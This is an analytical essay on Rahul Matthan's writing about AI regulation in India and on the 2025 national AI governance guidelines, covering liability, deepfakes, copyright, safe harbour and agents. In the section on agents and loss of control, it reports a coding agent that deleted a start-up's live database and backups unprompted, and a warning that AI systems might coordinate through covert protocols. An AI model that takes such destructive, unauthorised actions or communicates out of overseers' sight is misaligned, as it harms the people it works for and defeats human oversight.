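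The proposal is also hard to reconcile with *Beyond Consent*, in which Matthan wanted data controllers to pay for any harm because they were better placed than individuals to foresee it. Developers are likewise better placed to foresee harm than the people their models defame. His exception for weapons has a different problem, because liability after a biological attack would come too late. A stricter approach would need rules that apply before release, which is close to the kind of AI law he rejected two weeks later. He took comfort that responsible developers were working on the danger.

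Hindustan Times' *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026) makes nearly the opposite case. It argues that because monitoring AI is expensive, governments should hold AI companies liable for their products, as they do in other industries. This is close to Matthan's position in 2017. Agrawal's *India's AI Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore but zero money for victims* identifies a further gap. It points to failures in welfare payments and notes that no Indian statute allocates liability or compensation when a government algorithm causes harm. A claimant who loses a benefit this way is in much the same position as the driverless car's victim, and such cases can already arise in India.

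Matthan returned to these problems in 2025 in *Legal Evolution*, a Mint column on how technology has changed the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, common law courts made people pay almost automatically for the harm they caused. Once machines began to injure people, the courts required claimants to prove negligence, and later they let consumers sue manufacturers they had no contract with. In contract law, judges held that posting a letter of acceptance was enough to make a contract. They extended this rule to the telegraph but not to the telephone, because it was instantaneous.

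He expects AI to force similar changes. Makers of driverless cars and medical tools may try to escape liability by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what their products would do. The standard of professional care could rise, so that a doctor who does not ask an AI for a second opinion is negligent. Contracts are a harder problem, because contract law requires an offer and an acceptance, while AI agents may make hundreds of small agreements with each other that no human anticipated. He even treats legal personhood for AI as an open question in this column, though in 2018 he had dismissed the idea of giving copyright to algorithms as little more than treating computers as people.

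Matthan seems to have divided the question without saying so. He would apply existing criminal law to people who misuse AI, and let the law on autonomous harm develop, perhaps through the courts, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. This is a defensible position, but *A New AI Law* goes further by saying that existing law covers "pretty much any harm". If manufacturers can plausibly plead that an accident was unforeseeable, existing law does not reliably cover it. His two columns of late 2024 also favour developers, because they treat existing law as good enough when it punishes users but in need of rethinking when it would make developers pay.

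### The EU AI Act as a warning

Matthan's reluctance to support a new statute comes partly from watching the EU write one. He told Rajagopalan in the Mercatus Center interview that European negotiators "had to literally rewrite the whole thing" in the last year of talks, because they had drafted most of it before generative AI. He thought newer kinds of AI might overtake the law again before it passed. In *A New AI Law*, he also worries about the Brussels effect, the tendency of other countries to adopt EU rules, which he expected to push Indian regulators towards a similar law. The EU does hope for this kind of influence, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

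"The whole thing" is an exaggeration. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and this is still the basis of the Act. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), legislators made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. That was a large addition, but it shows that a legislature can respond to a new technology while still negotiating a bill.

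Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct the AI Now Institute, a think tank in New York. In *The EU AI Act Part 2*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, they also dispute that AI moves too fast for regulation to follow, and they regard "innovation versus regulation" as a lazy way to frame the choice. They have a point, at least for rules about how AI is used. A duty to test hiring software for bias makes sense whatever kind of model the software uses.

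Matthan's complaint about slowness has held up better. The EU amended the Act in 2026, before its main duties for high-risk systems took effect. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for eight listed categories of high-risk system will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and other high-risk rules from August 2028. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to disclose when people are dealing with AI.

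The amendments also simplify the duties of smaller organisations and tighten the restrictions on intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. The core duties remain, but they will apply more than six years after the Act was proposed. The Brussels effect has been weaker in India than Matthan feared, since the government chose non-binding guidelines in 2025.

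### Deepfakes and learned scepticism

In *A New AI Law*, Matthan treats deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of real people, as a matter for existing criminal law. Earlier that year, in *Liar's Dividend* (January 2024), he had been less confident that the law could reach the people who make them. That article begins with a clip in which the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar appears to recommend a mobile game and marvel that his daughter makes 180,000 rupees a day from it. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was planning rules to make social media platforms find and remove such videos, which Matthan called "shooting the messenger". He wrote that an effective remedy would have to target the source, but conceded that this is hard when anyone can make a deepfake with ordinary software after watching a few tutorials.

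Matthan puts his hope in scepticism. People took photographs as proof until darkroom tricks and then Photoshop made them suspicious, and he expects them to become suspicious of video too. His main worry is that once people doubt every recording, someone caught on camera doing wrong can dismiss the evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend", and Matthan offers no remedy for it.

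Scepticism works well enough against the Tendulkar clip, because the harm depends on people believing it. It does much less for the actor Rashmika Mandanna, another of Matthan's examples, whose face appeared in a widely shared fake video. Such a video can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. Relying on scepticism also leaves people to protect themselves by examining everything they see, much as they are supposed to study every privacy policy under notice and consent.

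Matthan weakened his own answer in May 2025 with *Forging the Narrative*, which discusses Wolfgang Beltracchi, a forger who fooled the art world for nearly four decades. A good forgery needs a convincing back-story, and AI can now produce these on an industrial scale, so a careful viewer who looks for supporting evidence may find that it is forged too. The forensic training he recommends for regulators would help show that a clip is fake, but it would not necessarily identify who made it. If that person is anonymous or abroad, the platform may be the only party an Indian regulator can reach, which is a good reason to put some duties on platforms.

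### Gemini, the 2024 advisory and safe harbour

In February 2024, answers from Google's Gemini model about politicians' ideologies angered the Indian government, which said they broke Indian law and that calling the product experimental was no defence. In *Learning from Failure*, published in Mint on 28 February, Matthan argued that inventions improve only when real people use them and find the faults, so innovators should be free to make some mistakes "without any fear of consequences".

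His model is civil aviation, where investigators study every accident and share their findings with the whole industry. After an Air France jet stalled and crashed in 2009, airlines improved their speed sensors and their procedures for recovering from a stall. Matthan wanted a global version of the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. He had also proposed that the G20 countries set up a task force to exchange early warnings.

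Sharing failures is a good idea, but the example of aviation does not support the part about consequences, because the industry learned from failure under some of the strictest rules of any business. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, the law requires investigations after accidents, and airlines must compensate the families of people who die.

Two days after the column, on 1 March, MeitY told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering users "under-tested and unreliable" AI, according to Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* reports start-ups' complaints that only giant companies could afford the testing and approval. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, replied that the advisory did not apply to start-ups, and that platforms could protect themselves from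 liability by seeking permission. MeitY dropped the permission requirement on 15 March, as IPRMENTLAW reported.

Nachiappan saw the reversal as a sign of nimbleness, but an official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory had resulted from another agency's influence and wasn't MeitY's own idea. Unlike aircraft certification, the advisory asked companies to get approval without setting a clear technical standard for them to meet.

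The minister's offer concerned safe harbour, the rule in section 79 of the Information Technology Act that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour* explains that platforms must meet due diligence requirements to qualify. In the Gemini column, Matthan left open whether this protection should extend to AI. He came close to supporting an extension in his liability proposal that November, which would work much like a safe harbour for developers by excusing isolated harms and giving notice before imposing liability.

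The reason for the protection doesn't easily extend to chatbots. A social network is protected from liability for a post because someone else wrote it, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. In *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026) find a similar difficulty in the Act's wording, which defines an intermediary by what it does with existing electronic records. Some AI services fit that definition, but it's hard to say whether chatbots do, even though the government's 2026 rules extend the intermediary framework to AI.

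### Copyright and training data

Copyright is where Matthan most clearly wants the law to change. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that ChatGPT could repeat its articles word for word. In Mint's *NYT v. the LLMs*, Matthan describes pasting the newspaper's prompts into his own ChatGPT account and getting only refusals and offers to summarise. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could have added a filter after seeing the complaint, and a model may have memorised an article even if it doesn't reproduce it.

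His argument about training is better. He says a model "reads" its training data and turns it into numerical weights instead of storing it. Search engines also crawl the web to build an index, and American courts have accepted this as fair use because the index transforms the material. But a search engine sends readers to the newspaper, while a chatbot's summary may make the visit unnecessary. Matthan did not think that AI threatened high-quality journalism, so he gave this difference little weight. The American courts have not settled the matter. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that all three parties in that case asked the judge for a ruling ahead of a possible trial.

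By December 2024 his position had shifted slightly. In *A New AI Law*, he accepts that copying a literary work without permission is "technically" a violation. But he argues that training does not offend the spirit of the law, because copyright protects the expression of ideas and not the ideas. He therefore wants India to consider a text and data mining exemption, which would let developers copy works in order to analyse them. Such an exemption makes sense for India because its Copyright Act lists specific permitted uses and has no open-ended fair use defence like the American one.

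Matthan cites Japan and Europe as models, but European law lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining, while Japan's exemption gives them no general right to do so. For publishers, this is the most important difference between the two. He doesn't say which approach he prefers.

Indian policy has since moved away from a free exemption. In December 2025 a committee set up by the government's industry department proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, but would have to pay royalties under a mandatory licence. This would still give developers the access Matthan wanted for them. Bharathwaj Ramakrishnan argues in *India's Intellectual Property Policy Needs Evidence, Not Faith* (The India Forum, 2026) that the government and the courts are expanding intellectual property rights, including over generative AI, without evidence that this encourages innovation.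 Ramakrishnan worries that stronger rights raise the cost of access and reduce competition, which is a broader case for limiting copyright than Matthan's concern for India's AI ambitions.

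## From newspaper column to government guidelines, 2025–2026

In July 2025 India's IT ministry, MeitY, appointed Matthan to the committee that would write its AI guidelines, which gave him a chance to turn these views into policy. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the committee. An earlier sub-committee had produced a draft that January, and the new committee had to revise it in light of more than 2,500 public comments. MeitY (2025) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November. The guidelines are not binding, but they advise ministries and regulators that can issue binding rules.

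Matthan's influence on the text is hard to isolate. Its lead writer was Amlan Mohanty, according to the biographical note in Mohanty's *Governing AI Agents* (2026). Mohanty also co-wrote the 2024 interview study that found little support in India for an AI law. Another committee member, Sharad Sharma, co-founded iSPIRT, a volunteer group that helped design UPI and DEPA, so Matthan was not its only advocate of writing rules into code. Where the text matches Matthan's columns, the committee agreed with him, but he did not necessarily write the passage. Most of the other members were officials, and none came from a consumer or civil liberties organisation.

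The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from an August 2025 report by a Reserve Bank of India panel on AI in finance. Matthan, Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Abhishek Singh of MeitY sat on both bodies, so they helped to write the principles and then to adopt them for the whole economy.

The principles are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Few governments would object to most of these, but innovation over restraint is contentious. Under it, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution, "all other things being equal". Other things are rarely equal once a regulator has evidence of harm, so the principle favours companies less than it seems to. But there is little evidence yet about new risks, and in those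 cases whoever wants caution has to justify it.

### Existing law and liability

The committee reached much the same conclusion about existing law as Matthan had in *A New AI Law*. It thought that current statutes could deal with many of AI's risks, including deepfake impersonation, and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

The committee was more careful than Matthan, though, about how much those statutes cover. It saw an "urgent need" to look for gaps, and gave an example not on his list. India forbids clinics to tell parents the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. The ban works largely by regulating clinics and ultrasound machines, so it may not stop someone from running a stored scan through an AI model. The committee also asked whether limits on collecting and reusing personal data are compatible with modern AI. Matthan had answered no in *Big Data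 Protection* six months earlier, but the committee left the question open.

The MeitY committee wants a company's liability to depend on what it does in the AI supply chain, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. This resembles ordinary negligence law and is more demanding than Matthan's November 2024 proposal to excuse developers for one-off harms. Some of his idea survives in the committee's reference to the Reserve Bank panel, which had recommended a "tolerant" attitude in finance to "first time/one-off aberrations". The committee left enforcement to each regulator and added that the "rule of law is paramount".

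Tolerance from the regulator is also a smaller concession than Matthan wanted. If the Reserve Bank decides not to fine a lender whose model wrongly refused a loan, the applicant may still have a claim against the lender.

The committee departed from Matthan's position on safe harbour. His liability proposal would have given developers an immunity much like the one in section 79 of the Information Technology Act. The committee thought that section 79 probably does not cover many systems that generate or modify content, and it asked for amendments to settle who is responsible for what.

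The committee departs most from Matthan's 2017 position on how to hold companies accountable. *Beyond Consent* called for compulsory audits and compensation, but the committee prefers voluntary measures such as transparency reports, self-certification, outside audits and scrutiny by competitors. It would, however, require companies to have a complaints procedure. A borrower rejected by a biased model could therefore complain, but no independent audit would be required to look for the bias.

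### Incident reports and the AI Safety Institute

Matthan's idea of learning from failure did better with the committee. In 2024 he had called for a global record of AI failures, modelled on aviation. The committee recommends a national database that would collect reports from smaller databases run by regulators and other bodies. Companies, public agencies and individuals could all report, and companies could do so confidentially. To encourage reporting, the system would not threaten penalties. Officials would look for patterns in the reports and use them to decide which risks need rules.

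Aviation safety relies partly on protecting people who report mistakes, but an airline also cannot choose whether investigators examine a crash. An AI company could keep an embarrassing failure to itself, so the database would probably collect many minor faults and miss some of the worst ones. Requiring reports of serious harm and keeping other reports confidential would be closer to Matthan's model.

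The committee gives technical work to the AI Safety Institute, which MeitY had recently set up under its IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI funding programme. The institute would test systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It could not fine a company or block a release, because enforcement would stay with bodies such as the Reserve Bank. A new inter-ministerial AI Governance Group would coordinate policy, advised by a committee of experts.

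Matthan's columns on AI law and liability do not discuss safety institutes, so the committee's plan does not show what he thinks of them. The plan does differ from what he recommended for digital infrastructure. He wanted standards bodies independent of companies and government departments, but the institute belongs to a government mission whose job includes promoting AI.

### Putting AI rules into code

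The third way appears most clearly in the committee's support for techno-legal regulation. The committee sums up the idea as "digital architecture enforces what law requires", and suggests using it to label AI-generated content, protect privacy during training, and make automated decisions more transparent. The Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief scientist, published a white paper on the approach in January 2026.

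The committee's worked example is DEPA for AI Training, which adapts the system that borrowers use to share bank records. Suppose a company wants to train a diagnostic model on scans from several hospitals. The hospitals and the company sign an electronic contract that sets out what the company may do. The hospitals encrypt the scans and send them to a sealed computing environment, which decrypts them only after checking the contract. The model is trained inside that environment, with some statistical noise to stop it from memorising individual patients. The company receives the trained model but never the scans.

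This fixes the weakness in DEPA that Matthan identified in 2024, because the company never has readable records to misuse. The committee acknowledges that privacy technology can make models perform worse and that the design offers little control over what happens after training. A hospital could protect every patient's privacy and still help produce a model that misdiagnoses women.

It is less clear that the approach can govern AI as it governs payments. A payment app has to follow UPI's rules because it is useless without a connection to the banks. An AI model needs no such connection. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer without going through any protocol. The developer in the hospital example accepts the contract only because the hospitals have data it can't get elsewhere. A developer that can scrape the data it needs from the web has no reason to enter the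 sealed environment.

Labels for deepfakes have the same problem. An honest company can add a watermark to every video its model makes, but a fraudster will use a model that adds none, or strip the watermark out. The committee acknowledges that malicious users can get around such tools. Its more promising suggestion is to certify genuine material. A camera or a news organisation could sign its footage, and viewers would learn to distrust footage without a signature. This resembles the verifiable credentials that Matthan recommended in *Ex Machina* in May 2025. People hold these credentials themselves, and anyone can check them without asking the issuer. Signing footage would also help with the "liar's dividend", because a politician could not easily dismiss signed footage as fake. But a bystander who films police violence on an old phone would have no signature to show.

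UPI's method fits AI agents better, because agents are useful only when they connect to other systems. An agent that pays a bill must go through a payment network, and the network could require proof that its owner authorised the amount. A similar open standard, the Model Context Protocol, already exists for connecting AI to outside data. India's National Statistics Office adopted it in early 2026, according to Carnegie Endowment research. Regulators could govern what AI systems can access, rather than what models can do, by attaching conditions to such connections and enforcing them automatically, whatever model the agent ran on.

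Someone still has to write the law before an engineer can encode it. The committee accepts this and advises regulators to use techno-legal tools where a policy is already in place. Software could compare a bank's loan approvals across castes, but it could not decide how large a gap is unlawful, and no general Indian statute sets that limit. Matthan's preference for broad principles and few new laws therefore leaves engineers little to encode in one of the areas where he first called for regulation.

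### Building models or using them

The guidelines also cover what India should do with AI, where Matthan's advice differs from part of the government's programme. In November 2025 he said that India should use existing models rather than build its own, but the government is doing both. By August 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. It was also helping four start-ups develop Indian foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, by covering up to a quarter of their computing costs.

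Ravindran, in *AI models for India*, is keener on building models, and sees an opportunity for Indian companies to make them for particular industries and for Indian languages. The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) is closer to Matthan's position. The think tank, where Matthan was once a fellow, doubts that India can build everything itself, and recommends open-source models and wide adoption. A survey by India's competition regulator, which Carnegie Endowment cites, found that 76% of Indian start-ups already build their applications on open-source technology.

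The risk of using other countries' models materialised on 12 June 2026, when the US government issued an export control order against two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that the order prompted calls in India for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year and for greater use of open-source and Chinese models.

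The episode weakens the case for depending on one foreign supplier more than the case for using existing models. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that MeitY began testing critical software with other advanced models instead of waiting for Mythos 5, while speeding up work on Indian ones. An open model is safer still, because the US government can't switch off a copy that is already running in India. But if the foreign companies that release the best open models stopped doing so, India would be left with ageing copies, which is a reason to keep some ability to build its own.

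The committee hopes India can catch up through digital public infrastructure. It argues that India can use its identity, payment and data systems to deliver AI services cheaply to people whom companies might otherwise ignore. The government already runs Bhashini, a platform for translation between Indian languages, and AIKosh, a shared library of datasets and models. AIKosh held 1,500 datasets in August 2025 and more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

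This extends the argument of *The Third Way*, but it also has the problems of the systems it is built on. If a farmer must pass an Aadhaar check to use an AI adviser, a failed fingerprint scan can deny him that service too. Running the models will also use a lot of electricity. Matthan argued in April 2025 that nuclear power would arrive too late for India's data centres, and suggested enhanced geothermal energy instead.

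### Agents, jobs and loss of control

Matthan's most detailed account of where AI might lead is a fictional column, *Possible Futures*, which Mint published in April 2025 as *Letter from 2035*. It is set in 2035 and looks back on a decade in which people handed more and more of their lives to AI agents.

In the story, agents start by scheduling meetings and soon negotiate contracts and invest money. People own so many that one agent's promises contradict another's. Owners argue they should not have to honour deals they never saw, but the courts rule against them. In 2029 an agent outlives its owner, and for six months some of his business contacts do not realise he is dead. Divorcing couples fight over a shared agent that knows both their secrets. People who cannot afford a good agent struggle to get services at all, so governments guarantee everyone a basic one.

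These are mostly problems for private law, and some will arise soon. In the story, the courts bind the owner, which gives businesses certainty but puts all the risk on an owner who may not understand what the agent is doing. Matthan objects to the same unfairness in consent forms.

Matthan ends the story by saying that people should have thought about this when agents first arrived, while they could still shape how agents behave. This is hard to reconcile with his 2017 statement that nobody can imagine regulation in advance, or with his 2024 wish to let innovators make mistakes without fear. A month before the story, he had offered a compromise in a column that recommended incremental regulation to keep pace with technology. Incremental regulation works if lawmakers can reverse a mistake, but in the story they can't, because by 2035 everyone depends on the agents.

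*Possible Futures* is about dependence rather than catastrophe. The people in it don't know how to shut down the dead man's agent only because it is entangled with so many others, and nothing in the story tries to seize power. The story doesn't indicate whether Matthan thinks advanced AI could threaten human survival.

The committee goes further than the story, listing loss of control among the main risks of AI and warning that advanced systems might coordinate with one another through covert protocols. The guidelines recommend human review at critical decision points, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed trading. They also recommend audit trails and regular testing in critical sectors. These precautions are sensible for a bank or a power grid, but they offer less protection against a dangerous model run outside any regulated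 sector. This is a weakness of India's policy of regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

*When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (Warrier, 2026) includes an interview in which one sceptical answer to fears of extinction is that a long series of decisions must come before anything happens in the real world. Agents weaken this answer because people use them to avoid making each decision. ThePrint describes an incident, reported in April 2026, in which a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a start-up's live database and its backups, although nobody at the company had decided to delete anything. The loss was limited to that company.

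International discussion of AI has moved towards the concerns that India prefers. The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, concentrated on existential risk. By the time India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the emphasis had shifted to AI's effects on people, the planet and progress, according to Carnegie Endowment research. The committee had hoped that its approach would appeal to other developing countries. A broader agenda gives those countries more say but leaves less time for the dangers that no single country can control.

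One of AI's more immediate effects is on jobs. Matthan (2025) says in *Human curiosity will see us through the AI revolution* that people usually overestimate how much a new technology will disrupt their lives in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. In *Possible Futures*, people lose work because it is more efficient for agents to deal with each other, even though human skills have not become redundant.

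Law, Matthan's profession, is a difficult case for the optimistic view. Junior lawyers learn judgement by doing research and writing first drafts, which AI can now do quickly and cheaply. A law firm that stops giving them this work will save money immediately but may run short of experienced lawyers ten years later. Curiosity will help the juniors who get hired, but someone still has to pay for their training.

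### Binding rules after all

The obvious criticism of the guidelines is that they depend on companies complying voluntarily. Some of this criticism comes from close to the committee. ThePrint reports on a paper from IIT Madras, Ravindran's university, that finds gaps in how consumer law assigns liability for harm from AI. The paper asks who is responsible when a system trained on biased data rejects a loan application, which is nearly the example Matthan used in 2017. Practising lawyers have similar doubts about agents. In JSA's *Legal Checkpoints for AI Agents Now Mission Critical, Say Experts* (2026), the lawyer Probir Roy Chowdhury says companies rely mainly on tort law and contracts to manage the risk. Contracts protect only the companies that sign them, so they don't help a stranger harmed by an agent.

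The committee replies that heavy rules would burden a young industry before anyone knows which harms are common in India. Voluntary measures would produce evidence, and regulators could make the useful ones compulsory later. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertain risks, provided the evidence arrives. The argument is weaker for harms already well documented, such as sexual deepfakes, and the government acted on those without waiting for voluntary measures.

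In February 2026, three months after the guidelines, the Indian government issued binding rules on synthetic content. Services that let people create such content must label it and, where feasible, embed a permanent identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are AI-generated and check the answers. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court or government order.

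The rules combine a techno-legal measure, the embedded identifier, with the kind of duty on platforms that Matthan had called "shooting the messenger" two years earlier. His objection is weaker against labelling, since a service that generates a video does more than carry it, and stronger against the three-hour limit. Matthan wrote in March 2025 that removing harmful content requires a delicate balance with free speech, and a platform with three hours to act will usually delete content before weighing the two. The committee had also asked for amendments to the Information Technology Act to clarify how it applies to AI, but the government changed only the rules made under the Act, so the doubts that Rajkotwala and Ghopesh raise about chatbots remain.

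After the government convened an expert committee in April 2026, its position on a separate AI law began to shift. In June, Nadkarni (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that officials were signalling they might move towards AI-specific legislation. Such a law would depart only partly from the advice of November 2025, since the committee that gave it had listed new laws for emerging risks among its long-term steps.
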